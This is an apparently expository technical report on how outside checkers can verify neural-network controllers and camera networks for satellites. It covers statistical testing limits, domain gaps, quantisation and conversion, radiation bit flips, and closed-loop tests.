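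Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that no statistical method could measure the reliability of life-critical software. The usual target for the most critical systems on airliners is less than one failure in a billion hours. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating that rate takes three billion hours of testing without a failure, or more than 340,000 years. Testing a thousand copies in parallel would still take more than 340 years.

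Butler and Finelli also rejected two shortcuts. The first is to use reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the falling rate of failures as programmers remove faults, but these also need too much testing. The second is to have separate teams write several versions of a program. If two versions each failed independently once in 30,000 hours, both would fail in the same hour only about once in a billion hours. But no feasible experiment can show that failures are independent at such low rates. Two networks from different vendors could easily fail on the same image, particularly if both vendors trained them with the same simulator.

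Nobody has overcome this argument for the most extreme reliability targets. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but recognises that ultra-high reliability is difficult to demonstrate this way. In a workshop talk, Strigini (2025) is more hopeful about smaller claims, suggesting that writing out the probabilistic argument may show that a claim is outlandish but that a more modest version could be proved, usually with some extra evidence.

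Many satellite owners need only modest reliability. An owner who can accept one failed docking in a thousand needs 3,000 successful trials. Even three million simulated dockings of 60 steps each would take only 180 million steps, less than a fifth of InnoCube's last round of training. Running enough tests is therefore feasible for a small controller in a simple simulator, but the results bound only the rate of failures that the simulator can produce. On flight hardware, three million real-time tests of 15 minutes each would take 85 years on one test bench.

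Another approach is to count evidence from outside the tests. In *Conservative claims about the probability of perfection of software-based systems*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues consider software simple enough to be "possibly perfect", meaning that it might never fail in a particular operating environment. They start with a probability that the software is perfect and update it as failure-free operation accumulates.

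A simple calculation shows how much this can help. Suppose a checker is 90% sure before testing that a controller is perfect. The checker assumes the worst about the other 10%, which is that the controller fails just over once in a million runs. If b is one in a million, the probability of the bad case after n successes is

0.1(1 − b)ⁿ / (0.9 + 0.1(1 − b)ⁿ).

The checker's doubt falls to 5% after about 750,000 tests instead of three million. But a checker who started out 95% sure would need no tests, so the result depends heavily on the starting confidence. For a small controller, a formal proof could help justify a high starting confidence. The approach does not suit neural networks that process camera images, because they make at least a few errors on almost any large set of images.

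### When flight differs from the test

All of these limits assume that the test inputs come from the same distribution as the inputs in flight. Suppose a network fails on half of all images with glare and on no others. If 1% of test images and 20% of flight images have glare, the network fails on 0.5% of test images and 10% of flight images. Running more tests of the same kind would only make the estimate of the 0.5% rate more precise.

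A checker who knows how common glare will be in flight can correct for it. The domain gap is harder to correct for, because flight images may differ from the test images in ways nobody has listed. Real cameras add noise, sunlight in orbit is harsh, and both the camera and the target's surfaces deteriorate in space.

Researchers have studied this gap most thoroughly for camera-based navigation. *Bridging the Domain Gap for Flight-Ready Spaceborne Vision* (Park and D'Amico, 2024) describes SPEED+, a public set of images of Tango, a satellite from the PRISMA mission. It contains 59,960 synthetic images and 9,531 photographs of a mock-up, which robots at Stanford University moved into known positions. Light boxes provided diffuse lighting for 6,740 of the photographs, and a lamp that imitates the Sun provided harsh lighting for the other 2,791.

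Stanford and ESA used SPEED+ for a competition that ran from October 2021 to March 2022. Entrants received the synthetic images labelled with the correct positions and orientations, and the laboratory images without labels. The winners had average orientation errors of 3.2° on the light-box images and 2.7° on the sun-lamp images, but both winning teams had included the unlabelled laboratory images in their training. The rules allowed this, but it makes the scores poor evidence about a new mission, since no one has images of the target before the spacecraft arrives. In a follow-up contest, an entry called EagerNet had errors of 1.7° and 2.7° without using the laboratory images.

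Park and D'Amico then trained dozens of networks on synthetic images alone and also tested them on 25 real photographs of Tango in orbit. These are the average orientation errors for some of them, in degrees:

| Network | Synthetic | Light box | Sun lamp | Flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPNv3, basic changes to training images | 0.64 | 6.5 | 13.2 | 36.5 |
| SPNv3, stronger changes | 0.72 | 4.7 | 8.5 | 2.2 |
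| SPNv3, stronger changes and larger images | 0.47 | 3.2 | 4.5 | 1.8 |
| HRFormer-S | 0.94 | 6.8 | 10.6 | 37.9 |
| MobileNetV3-L | 0.91 | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.5 |

The "changes" are random alterations to the training images. The basic ones include noise, blur and different brightness, and the stronger ones also distort surface textures so that the network relies less on texture. The network trained with only basic changes did slightly better on synthetic images than the one trained with stronger changes, but its average error in flight was 36°, compared with 2° for the other. A checker who had tested only on synthetic images would have chosen the wrong network. Tests on the laboratory images ranked the two correctly.

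But the last two networks ranked differently on the laboratory images than in flight. HRFormer-S did better than MobileNetV3-L under both kinds of lighting and far worse in flight. With so few flight images, a handful of large errors can dominate the average, since a 180° error on one image adds 7° to it. It would take about five such errors to produce HRFormer-S's average, so a single bad image cannot explain the difference. However, each result comes from a single training run, and another run might come out differently.

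Average error is also a poor basis for deciding whether to fly. A docking spacecraft can probably cope with an error of 2° in every image, but a sudden error of 160° could be dangerous even if all the other estimates were perfect. A checker should first choose a limit, such as 10°, and count every estimate with a larger error as a failure. If a network stayed within the limit on all 25 flight images, its failure rate could still be as high as 11%. That figure assumes the images are 25 independent tests, which is doubtful because they all show one satellite on one mission.

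Park and D'Amico call SPNv3 "flight ready". Its speed on a small graphics processor supports this claim better than its accuracy does. The laboratory images were all taken within 10 m of the target, and the mock-up's surfaces differ from those of the real satellite. In the comparisons above, the researchers also cropped each image around Tango's known location, which a spacecraft would have to find for itself. Their earlier work showed that further training in orbit could close the remaining gap in orientation accuracy, but this would produce a network that no checker had tested.

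### Artificial test images and who checks them

Flight images are scarce, so most tests use substitutes. *Enabling Robust, Real-Time Verification of Vision-Based Navigation through View Synthesis* (Neuhalfen, Grzymisch and Sánchez-Gestido, 2025) compares the two usual sources, rendering programs and robotic laboratories. Rendering programs such as PANGU and SurRender calculate images from a 3D model. They can imitate many optical effects, but they need accurate models of shapes and surfaces, and they run slowly, which makes them hard to use in real-time tests. Robotic laboratories use a real camera, so their images include its noise and distortion, but they offer a limited range of positions and often need a scaled-down mock-up.

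Neuhalfen's team at ESA added a third source of images, a program called VISY-REVE that turns an existing image into the view from a nearby position. It works fast enough to produce new images as a simulated spacecraft moves, so a checker can see how the network's errors affect the rest of an approach. If the camera only rolls about its line of sight, the program just rotates the picture. If the camera moves around the target, the new view should include surfaces that were hidden in the original, and the program has little information for drawing them. The team therefore developed a measure of how far apart two views are, which helps predict the error in a new view and find viewpoints with too few images. A new view also keeps any flaws in the lighting or surfaces of the original.

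A renderer can contain mistakes, so someone has to check it too. If the same renderer produced the training images, the vendor is poorly placed to do this, because the network has learned to work with the renderer's flaws. An outside checker could photograph a mock-up of the satellite from measured positions under measured light and render the same scenes. Known points on the satellite should appear at the same pixels in both versions, and brightness and noise should match. The checker should then run the network on both images in each pair. Networks often rely on textures that people ignore, so images that look alike to a person may still produce different answers.

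This comparison would show only that the renderer matches the laboratory. To test whether the laboratory matches conditions in orbit, the checker needs real flight images, and even a few are valuable. A second renderer from another supplier would help expose programming errors, but both renderers would produce the same wrong image if they used the same faulty 3D model of the target.

### Covering the operational domain

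A random sample contains few examples of rare conditions, so a checker also needs tests that deliberately cover the operational domain. Agogino and colleagues want the data to include the full range of every condition and the valid combinations of conditions. Even ten conditions with three values each, such as near, middle and far for distance, have 59,049 combinations.

Combinatorial testing keeps the number of tests manageable by covering every combination of values for any two or three conditions, rather than for all conditions at once. It relies on the assumption that most failures depend on only a few conditions. For example, suppose a checker varies the distance, the Sun's direction, the background and the target's rotation, giving each three values numbered 0, 1 and 2. There are 81 combinations of all four conditions, but nine tests are enough to include every pair of values for any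 two. If a and b are the values of the first two conditions, each of the nine tests uses a different pair of a and b. The third condition's value is the remainder when a + b is divided by 3, and the fourth's is the remainder when a + 2b is divided by 3.

A network that fails only when three particular values coincide could still pass, because nine tests cover only nine of the 27 combinations of values for any three conditions. A network could also pass and then fail at values between the ones tested, or because of a condition nobody listed, such as a trigger someone hid in the training data.

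EASA's *MLEAP*, a research project that ended in May 2024, looked for ways to measure whether a data set is complete. For the project, Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis reviewed more than 80 publications and tools and tried the most promising ones on aviation data. They found almost no tools made for measuring completeness. They also identified more than fifteen factors that affect completeness and representativeness, but no method they tested could separate out even some of them. An expert had to interpret every result.

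It is hard to calculate what share of all relevant situations a data set contains, partly because a checker would have to know the full range of those situations and how often each occurs. For the Moon tracker, the phases of the Moon are easy to list, but the ways stray light can enter the camera are not. A data set can therefore get a high coverage score and still lack conditions that were left off the list.

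MLEAP also describes a conflict between representing reality and covering rare cases, since a data set with enough rare cases contains too many of them to be representative. A checker can resolve this with two test sets. One follows the expected mix of flight conditions and gives the overall failure rate. The other gives rare conditions extra weight and shows where the network is weak. The checker can also estimate the overall rate from the second set by multiplying the failure rate in each condition by that condition's expected share of the flight and adding the results. In the earlier example, a 50% failure rate under glare, with glare expected for 20% of the flight, gives 10%.

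### Searching for failures

Adaptive stress testing searches directly for failures, using the result of each simulation to choose the next one. Researchers first developed it to test systems that prevent aircraft collisions. The tester lists possible disturbances, such as sensor noise, weak thrusters or delayed commands, and estimates how likely each one is. A search program then chooses the disturbances at every step of a simulation. The program often uses reinforcement learning, much as a neural controller does, but its reward is highest when likely disturbances make the spacecraft fail.

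The second part of the reward matters because almost any controller fails if the disturbances are extreme enough. Suppose either three pushes of one standard deviation each or a single push of three standard deviations would cause a collision. If the pushes follow a normal distribution, the three small ones are e³, or about 20, times as likely as one large push and two steps with no push. The search therefore favours the small pushes, from which engineers also learn more about what could really happen.

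A docking controller that collides once in 100,000 approaches would probably pass 3,000 random tests, whereas a good search might find the collision within a few thousand simulations. But if the search finds nothing, the 3/n rule does not apply, because the tests were not a random sample of flight conditions. The search may also have missed the conditions that cause a collision. A checker therefore needs both random tests and a search.

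It also helps to know which parts of the target a camera network uses. In *NeRF-based Visualization of 3D Cues Supporting Data-Driven Spacecraft Pose Estimation*, Legrand, Detry and De Vleeschouwer (2025) trained an image generator to produce pictures from which an existing network would estimate the right position and orientation. The generator was not trained to make the pictures look like the satellite, so they mainly contained the features the network used. For SPNv2, a predecessor of SPNv3, these were mostly edges and asymmetrical parts such as antennas and sun sensors. A checker could then test the network on images in which an antenna is missing or in shadow. Unlike ordinary tests, the method requires access to the network's weights.

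### A wildfire detector and its outside testers

The ACTIONS project shows how a checker's own data can change the assessment of a network. The University of York and Craft Prospect, a space company in Glasgow, developed a network that would run on eight small satellites and detect wildfires. According to the University of York's *Autonomous Capabilities and Trusted Intelligent Operations iN Space (ACTIONS)*, the team tested the system in a realistic mission simulator.

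*Creating a Safety Assurance Case for a Machine Learned Satellite-Based Wildfire Detection* (Hawkins, Picardi and colleagues, 2023) applies the AMLAS procedure, which Petrucci's Aerosafe method also builds on. AMLAS has six stages, covering scope, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. At each stage, the developers collect evidence for part of a written argument that the network is safe enough, so reviewers can see which claim each test supports.

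The team based its requirements on NASA's existing fire alert service. The network had to detect 95% of fires, locate them to within six pixels (180 m), and raise no more than 52 false alarms a month. It had to meet these requirements on five types of land, including cities, and with different fire sizes, levels of cloud cover, seasons and times of day.

The developers trained the network on Landsat-8 satellite images of South America. On 1,000 held-out image tiles, it missed fires in eight and raised no false alarms. If the tiles were independent, the network misses fires in at most about 1.4% of such tiles, with 95% confidence, which looks well within the requirement.

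People from another organisation then collected new images from places such as New Zealand, North Dakota and Tokyo, without telling the developers which ones contained fires. The network failed on every urban image, with many false detections. It also failed on one other image, putting the fire in the wrong place for reasons that are still unclear. Hawkins and colleagues concluded that the network was unsuitable for cities and that the safety argument should state this limit.

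The training labels may explain the urban failures. They came from an automatic program that the team knew could mistake intense heat in a city for a fire. The same program labeled the developers' held-out tiles, so a network that learned this mistake could repeat it there and still be scored as correct.

For the final tests, on simulated passes over Oregon, the team planned to compare the network's results with NASA's fire records. But the NASA satellites had passed over at different times, so the team judged the images by eye instead, using three levels of strictness. The most lenient level gave no errors, the middle one gave 4 missed fires and 27 false alarms, and the strictest gave 7 missed fires and 96 false alarms. Hawkins and colleagues describe the strictest result as a marginal failure to meet the limit of 52 false alarms a month, but "marginal" seems too mild because 96 is well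 above 52. A checker should decide what counts as an error before seeing any results.

The outside images were better than the developers' own, but both sets came from Landsat-8, as did the images of Oregon. The planned satellites would carry a similar but different camera, and none of these tests could reveal a domain gap between the two cameras' images.

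## Checking that the network on board is the network that was verified

The tests and proofs described so far apply to a network as its developers trained it, usually on a workstation using 32-bit floating-point numbers. A satellite normally carries a converted version, which software tools have translated into another format, often shrunk, and compiled for a processor that may use 8-bit integers. After launch, radiation can change the stored weights. A proof about the original network may therefore not hold for the one on board.

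| Step | What can change | Whose tool usually does it | What an outside checker can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export | Details that the exchange format leaves open | The maker of the training software | Run both versions on the same inputs |
| Pruning | Small weights become zero, or whole neurons disappear | The developer's training library | Repeat the tests and proofs on the pruned network |
| Quantisation | Weights and intermediate values become small integers | The training library or the chip maker's toolkit | Compare outputs, or calculate a limit on the difference |
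| Compilation | The order of calculations; some operations merge or give way to others | The chip maker, or a separate code generator | Read the generated code, if it is readable |
| Execution | Rounding in the chip, and bit flips | The chip maker | Run the flight file on the same type of chip and test it with faults |

ECSS suggests repeating the earlier tests on the optimised network. It also suggests testing again on the flight processor, because speed and power consumption depend on the hardware.

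### Exchange formats

The most widely used exchange format is ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange). An ONNX file contains the network's weights and a graph of its operations, such as multiplying by a table of weights or applying a relu. Verification tools also read ONNX, so a checker can give a solver the same file that the vendor gives its compiler. But according to *VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026), ONNX still lacks a formal semantics, a mathematical definition of what every file means. Two tools can therefore interpret the same file differently without either being clearly wrong.

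ONNX has a written specification, but it sometimes omits critical details of an operation, as Valot, Fabre and colleagues at Airbus Helicopters and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA found in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (2025). They also note that the format does not define what happens when a result is too large for its number type. An 8-bit integer runs from −128 to 127, so one tool might turn 127 + 1 into −128 while another leaves it at 127. If that number set the torque in a satellite controller, the first tool would command full torque in the opposite direction.

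The definitions also change over time. *Analysis of Failures and Risks in Deep Learning Model Converters* (2023) counted 18 successive sets of ONNX operations, with 149 additions and 217 updates. Whoever checks a file has to record which set it uses. They also have to run ONNX's checking program separately because, according to ONNX's security documentation, loading a file does not start that program.

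The SONNX working group is defining a safety-related profile of ONNX with precise rules. Jenn presented its aims and first results in *SONNX*, a 2026 conference talk. Critical Software, a participant, describes its work as writing formal definitions of the operations and graphs so that a computer can check properties of a model. With such definitions, a checker could establish that a compiler implements an operation correctly, whereas at present it can often show only that two tools agree.

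### How closely the copy must match

Two correct programs running the same network can give slightly different results. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 is 0, because the format rounds 100,000,001 to 100,000,000. Subtracting first gives 1. To make two versions agree to the last bit, engineers would have to use the same number format in both, and perform every operation in the same order with the same registers and arithmetic units. They would also have to reverse-engineer the training software, which changes regularly.

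Valot and colleagues propose an error budget instead. For any input,

|flown − truth| ≤ |original − truth| + |flown − original|.

If the requirement allows an error of 1.0 and the original network is never off by more than 0.55 in its tests, the flown network may differ from the original by up to 0.45. The team tried this on a network that estimates an aircraft's weight. It had to meet requirements on eight measures of error, and the strictest allowed a difference of only 0.008. These were the largest differences on 4,288 test samples:

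| Number format | Largest difference | Within 0.008? |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point, on an embedded processor | 0.0000007 | yes |
| 16-bit integer | 0.0004 | yes |
| 14-bit integer | 0.002 | yes |
| 16-bit floating point | 0.003 | yes |
| 12-bit integer | 0.02 | no |
| bfloat16, a less precise 16-bit floating point | 0.02 | no |
| 10-bit integer | 0.03 | no |

The team did not try 8-bit integers, which many accelerators use. Since 10 bits were too few, 8 would probably have failed too. Other networks may tolerate coarser numbers, particularly if they only choose between classes.

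This comparison suits an outside checker because the original network supplies the expected outputs, so the checker can use millions of unlabelled inputs. But the comparison covers only those inputs, and Valot and colleagues leave a proof of the error margin to future work.

A checker can calculate a guaranteed limit on rounding error by hand for a simple case. Suppose an 8-bit format stores weights between −1 and 1 in steps of 1/127. Rounding then changes each weight by at most 0.0039. In a neuron with 64 inputs, each between −1 and 1, the weighted sum can change by at most 64 × 0.0039, or 0.25. If the rounding errors are random, most of them cancel and the sum typically changes by 0.02 or less. The guaranteed limit is more than ten times this typical error, and later layers can widen this gap.

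The solvers used for proofs about single networks can give tighter limits. The checker uses the solver to search for an input on which the two networks' outputs differ by more than the budget. The solver treats each rounding as an unknown error of up to half a step. However, it has to analyse both networks at once.

### Accuracy lost to quantisation

Engineers know a network's weights before they quantise it, but the intermediate values depend on the input. They therefore run a set of calibration images through the network and choose an integer scale that covers the values they see. In flight, the integer version cuts off any larger value. If the calibration images contain no glare, the scale may be too narrow for an image with glare.

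In *Hardware-Accelerated Instance Segmentation for Resource-Constrained Space Robotics with Criticality Analysis*, Shete, Kücüker and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on a network that outlines rocks and craters for a small lunar rover. They used mean average precision, a score that runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the network misses objects or reports false ones.

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
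| 32-bit floating point | 0.802 |
| 8-bit, random calibration images | 0.749 |
| 8-bit, random images, with average errors in each layer corrected | 0.768 |
| 8-bit, selected images, with the same correction | 0.786 |

For the last version, the team selected calibration images that produced widely varying values inside the network. This choice alone raised the score by 0.018, with the same trained weights. To reproduce the flight network, a checker therefore needs the calibration images and the quantisation tool's settings as well as the weights.

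Quantisation can also leave a network's score almost unchanged. *Quantized Edge Inference of a Self-Supervised SAR-Optical Encoder on Commodity x86 Hardware* (2026) reports that converting a network for radar and optical satellite images to 8-bit integers changed its score from 0.5494 to 0.5500, less than the variation between repeated runs. The loss has to be measured for each network. The checker should also compare the original and converted versions image by image, because the converted network might correct ten old mistakes and make ten new ones, leaving the average unchanged.

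### Readable code and closed compilers

ACETONE, a code generator from ONERA and its partners, turns a trained network into C code that engineers can inspect. *Extension of ACETONE C code generator for multi-core architectures* (Aït-Aïssa, Carle and colleagues, 2026) describes how it reads a description of the network, in ONNX or one of three other formats, and uses templates to write a block of C for each layer. The blocks run in a fixed order and store their results in memory reserved in advance. A reviewer can match each block with its layer and use a separate tool to calculate the code's longest possible running time. ACETONE is meant to make certification easier, but using it does not certify the resulting code.

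ACETONE originally used a single processor core, and the 2026 extension spreads the work over several. On an image network, four cores reduced the calculated worst-case time by only 8%, from 29 billion cycles to 26.8 billion, because two large layers still ran one after the other. Even at a billion cycles a second, the four-core time is about 27 seconds per image. The timing tool did not support the test board's processor, so the team calculated these figures for a different one. Verifying a real satellite would require a bound for the processor it carries.

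The code generators also support only some ONNX operations. Valot's team always had to adjust the exported file to suit them. None of the generators could handle the aircraft-weight network, so the team rebuilt it by hand in SCADE, a design tool for safety-critical software. A checker should compare the network's outputs before and after such manual work.

Speed and memory are not serious obstacles for a controller as small as InnoCube's. An outside checker could also write a separate program to run the same weights and compare its results with the vendor's. Large camera networks usually need an accelerator, whose tools are harder to inspect. *Towards Autonomous Aircraft Surveillance from Nanosatellites through On-Board Inference* (2026) describes a chain of three tools for an aircraft detector meant for nanosatellites. The first exports the network, the second quantises it, and the third,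 the Edge TPU Compiler, turns it into instructions for Google's chip. Scholz and Mess point out in *Model Management Service* that TensorFlow Lite, whose file format this chain uses, was not designed for safety-critical systems.

Compiling a network can also require changing it. AMD's Vitis AI tools could not compile the lunar rover's network as designed, so Shete's team replaced the activation function in every neuron, redesigned a part that weighs different features of the image, and gave fixed sizes to arrays whose sizes had varied. The modified network computes a different function, so tests of the published network are weak evidence about how the rover's network behaves.

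With a closed compiler, the checker can still run the final file on the same type of chip and compare its outputs with those of the original network. Small test networks with one operation each help locate any differences. But the checker cannot read the compiler's code to look for an error that appears only with rare inputs.

### AIVIONIC

AIVIONIC, an ESA project led by the company Deimos, included such a comparison on hardware. *AIVIONIC* (Hinz, Parreira and colleagues, 2023) describes camera-based navigation for a lunar landing and for the capture of Envisat, a defunct satellite. For Envisat, one network finds the satellite in the image and another finds keypoints on it, as in the parked-aircraft method described earlier. The team developed the networks on PCs and moved them to Intel's Myriad chips, which accelerate image processing.

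The project compared the PC and Myriad versions and reported "good agreement", illustrated with pictures. It gave neither the largest difference nor a limit for it. An outside checker would want both, with the difference measured, for example, as the greatest distance in pixels between matching points over a stated set of images.

In simulated approaches to Envisat, orientation errors stayed well within the required 5°, but position errors met the 25 cm requirement only near the end. In the landing simulations, 15% of runs exceeded the horizontal error limit at some point while the spacecraft was matching craters to a map. In the later phase, when it tracked craters from one image to the next, 5% of runs diverged completely. The team tested the complete landing system on the hardware, but tested only separate parts of the Envisat system. The landing demonstrator reached technology readiness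 level 4 out of 9, which means it worked in a laboratory.

AIVIONIC also added a monitor that compares the pattern of active neurons with patterns recorded from training images. In one Envisat test, the monitor rejected all 10 images with glint, but also 7 of 20 normal ones. The team built the final set of patterns only after moving the network to the chip, presumably because conversion can change which neurons are active.

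### What a bit flip does

The damage from a bit flip depends on which bit changes. A 32-bit floating-point number has one bit for its sign, eight for an exponent E and 23 for a fraction. Its size is usually

(1 + fraction) × 2^(E − 127).

For a weight of 0.5, the fraction is 0 and E is 126, or 01111110 in binary. Flipping the top exponent bit makes E 254, and the weight becomes 2^127, about 1.7 × 10³⁸. Flipping the last fraction bit instead changes the original weight by only about 0.00000006. The effect also depends on the original weight, since a weight of 2.0 has an E of 10000000 in binary, and flipping the same top bit makes the weight 0.

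Simulations show the same pattern. *Fault injection analysis of Real NVP normalising flow model* (2025) reports that in a network that detects satellite anomalies, bit flips in the exponent caused the serious damage and flips in the fraction caused none. *TreeFI* (2026) reports that flipping the same bit in an image network's intermediate values could be harmless in one range of values and severe in another. A checker who injects faults should therefore sample different values as well as different bits.

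A bit flip cannot change an 8-bit integer nearly as much. Flipping the sign bit of 64 (01000000) gives −64, so a weight of about 0.5 becomes about −0.5. This could still make a controller push the wrong way, but the changed weight cannot dominate all the others. Quantisation may therefore reduce accuracy but also limit the damage from radiation.

*Safe-NEureka* (Tedeschi, Ghionda and colleagues, 2026) puts the typical rate of bit flips in low Earth orbit at about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per bit per day. InnoCube's 11,000 weights would occupy 352,000 bits as 32-bit numbers, so at that rate one bit would flip about every 16 years. A camera network with 25 million 8-bit weights would have a flip about every ten days. In geostationary orbit, an extreme solar event can raise the rate to 0.01 per bit per day, which would cause about 3,500 flips a day in InnoCube's small controller.

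### Accelerators in a particle beam

Radiation can hit more than the weights. In *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator on a Zynq UltraScale+*, Memon, Graczyk and colleagues (2026) exposed a whole circuit board to protons while it classified small photographs. They chose an open accelerator because closed designs make it difficult to develop protection that others can verify. The board had no special protection against radiation.

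The program stopped seven times. Two of the stops required restarting the program, four required a reboot or reset, and one ended after the team switched off both the beam and the power. The board also gave wrong answers twice without stopping. In the longer episode, it classified 61 images correctly and then labelled the next 39 "bird", although the test set contained no birds. During this episode, answers kept arriving every 23 to 24 milliseconds, the power readings were normal, and the system log showed no related error. A memory test just before the run had also passed. The wrong answers continued until a scheduled reload ended the run.

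If InnoCube's controller failed this way, it would send 39 wrong commands over 39 seconds. A watchdog that checks only whether commands arrive on time would not react. The satellite would need to check the network's outputs, for example by running the network on a stored input and comparing the result with the stored correct output.

Engineers use a cross-section to convert such results into a failure rate. The cross-section is the number of events divided by the number of particles per square centimetre. For wrong answers under the wide beam, the cross-section was 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ cm². If an orbit exposed the board to 10 million similar protons per square centimetre each day, the board would start giving wrong answers about once every 625 days. This estimate is based on only two events, so the 95% range is wide, from once in 170 days to once in nearly 14 years.

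All nine events happened with a wide beam that also hit the main memory and other parts of the board. None happened with a narrower beam aimed at the processor, but the team ran those tests first, so accumulated damage could also explain the difference. No record of the answers survived for 30 of the 92 test blocks. The surviving records contain only the chosen class, not the underlying scores, so they would not reveal smaller numerical errors, which could matter to a controller.

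A proton test of Google's TPU, a chip for data centres, also produced mainly silent errors. They came mostly from the chip's logic and internal memory, according to *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (2025). Error correction in the main memory alone would not have prevented them.

Such tests are still uncommon. *FPGA-Based Neural Network Accelerators for Space Applications* (2025) reviewed 47 papers on accelerators in programmable chips and found only one research group that had combined triplication with repair of the chip's configuration, tested the result in a beam and reported a failure rate. *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2* (2026) notes that fault rates for programmable chips do not transfer directly to finished chips such as AIVIONIC's Myriad X. A project that uses a closed chip therefore needs beam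 tests of that chip.

### How much protection helps

Triplication runs the same calculation on three copies of a circuit and uses the majority result. If each copy fails independently once in 1,000 runs, at least two fail in the same run only about three times in a million. Triplication takes more than three times the chip area and power of a single circuit. It also doesn't protect against a badly trained network, since all three copies would produce the same wrong command.

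Tedeschi and colleagues reduced this cost by triplicating only the accelerator's small control unit. The two halves of the main circuit do the same work, and a mismatch between their results triggers a recovery. In simulated fault injection, this reduced faulty runs by 96%. It also reduced speed by 48%, but the satellite can switch off the duplication for less critical work. The design has not been through a beam test.

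Range checks need fewer computing resources. Before launch, engineers record the normal range of values in each layer, and the flight software cuts off or rejects anything outside it. This would stop the effects of a weight of 10³⁸, but could easily miss a weight changing from 64 to −64. *A Radiation-Hardened, Fault-Aware Quantized Neural Network That Self-Heals* (Ma and Bloom, 2026) adds that cutting off large values mainly helps networks that choose between classes. It can harm networks that output a quantity, because the size of the values matters. These would include a controller that outputs torque.

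Ma and Bloom's method trains the network so that the weights in each row follow a smooth pattern. During flight, the software detects weights that break the pattern and estimates them from the others. In simulations with six networks, if a 5% increase in error was acceptable, the method allowed about 2.0 times as long between reloads of clean weights. Ordinary error-correcting memory, which repairs one flipped bit per word, allowed 1.6 times as long. For a 50% increase in error, the figures were 2.0 and 1.1. About a third of the simulated hits changed several neighbouring bits, which makes single-bit correction less effective. However, the repair can alter healthy weights, so a checker would have to test the network with the repair running.

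Because the weights normally do not change, the satellite can also calculate a checksum of the weights file and compare it with the value the checker recorded before launch. If the two differ, the satellite reloads the file. The checksum also confirms that operators uploaded the right version, but it cannot detect a fault in the logic that does the arithmetic.

### What evidence about the original still covers

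A proof about the original network also covers the flown one if their outputs never differ by more than the proof's margin. Suppose a checker proves that the original never commands more than 0.9 of a permitted torque of 1. If converting the network to integers changes the command by at most 0.05, the flown network never commands more than 0.95. Without such a limit on the difference, the checker has to repeat the proof on the integer version.

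In closed loop, the difference acts as a disturbance at every step. An error of 0.01 newtons changes the speed of the 12 kg docking spacecraft by about 0.0008 m/s each second. A proof that already allows for disturbances of that size still holds, but the Stanford team's docking certificates leave a much smaller margin. They guarantee only that V falls by 10⁻⁷ at each step, so even a slight change in thrust could invalidate them. The checker would have to verify them again with the converted controller.

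Test results carry over more easily. If the original network fails on at most 0.1% of inputs, and the conversion significantly changes the answer on at most 0.001%, the flown network fails on at most 0.101%. The checker could support these two limits by running 3,000 labelled tests of the original without a failure and 300,000 unlabelled comparisons of the two networks without a significant difference. Each limit then has 95% confidence, and their sum has at least 90%. Both sets of inputs must resemble those in flight, and the comparisons must run the flight file on the same type of chip as the one on board.

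All these arguments depend on the weights and the hardware being intact. After a bit flip, the satellite is running a network that nobody has tested. The earlier evidence applies again only once the satellite has cleared the fault and restored the verified file.

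## Closed-loop tests on the ground and in orbit

A closed-loop test checks how well a network steers by connecting it to a satellite or a simulator, so that each command changes the next input as it would in flight. Comparing outputs on stored inputs can confirm that a satellite carries the right network, but it can't show whether the network steers well, because stored inputs don't respond to commands.

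### What recorded data leaves out

Traditional spacecraft testing often replays data recorded from a simulation, according to Hobbs and colleagues. Replay can show that the software runs on the flight computer, accepts the right messages and finishes in time. But the recorded data doesn't respond to the network's commands, so even a command that would have sent the satellite spinning doesn't change the data that follows.

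The Moon tracker's network scored above 0.9 out of 1 for marking the Moon's pixels, but this gave no warning of what happened when it began to steer. On the first attempt, in November 2025, the program crashed. On the second, the Kalman filter that estimated the Moon's position diverged. Lupu and colleagues then made five more runs in January 2026, all with the same network:

| Run | Images per second | Correction, as a multiple of the measured error | Images in the camera's buffer | Average error in pixels |
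|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 January | 1 | 2 | 4 | 200 |
| 9 January | 1 | 2 | 1 | 580 |
| 10 January | 2 | 1 | 1 | 177 |
| 26 January | 2 | ½ | 1 | 7 |
| 30 January | 2 | ½ | 1 | 14 |

The buffer held four images and a new one arrived each second, so the network could be processing an image several seconds old. The average error fell from hundreds of pixels to about ten without any change to the network.

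Delay can keep a satellite swinging around its target even when each command is right for the image it is based on. Suppose the satellite is 1° off target and each command corrects the whole error in the latest image. Without delay, the error disappears in one step. If every image is one step old, the errors are 1, 1, 0, −1, −1, 0, 1, 1, repeating indefinitely. With the same delay but only half the error corrected each time, the errors are 1, 1, 0.5, 0, −0.25, −0.25, −0.125, and the swinging dies away, yet all the commands in these examples would look reasonable in a replay.

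### The sequence of tests

Engineers usually start with a simulation and then replace simulated parts with real ones, so that cheap tests catch most mistakes before expensive tests begin.

| Stage | What is real | What it can newly expose |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Only the network | A poor strategy, or rare combinations of conditions that defeat it |
| Processor in the loop | The flight computer and its software | Late commands, wrong message formats, errors in the surrounding code |
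| Hardware in the loop | Control electronics, wheels, some sensors | Slow or uneven responses, faulty connections |
| Physical emulation | Movement, light, sometimes contact | Camera noise, imperfect motion, trouble when two bodies touch |
| Orbit | Everything | Effects that every earlier model left out |

The first simulations use textbook equations and run fast enough for thousands of trials. Later ones add details such as the limits of the wheels, and engineers check them against data from real spacecraft. For a processor test, a simulator on an ordinary computer sends the flight computer an observation. The network returns a command, and the simulator calculates how the satellite would move and sends the next observation. In a hardware test, the command also passes through a real control board to real wheels. These tests normally run in real time, so a 15-minute manoeuvre takes 15 minutes,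 and a project has time for far fewer of them.

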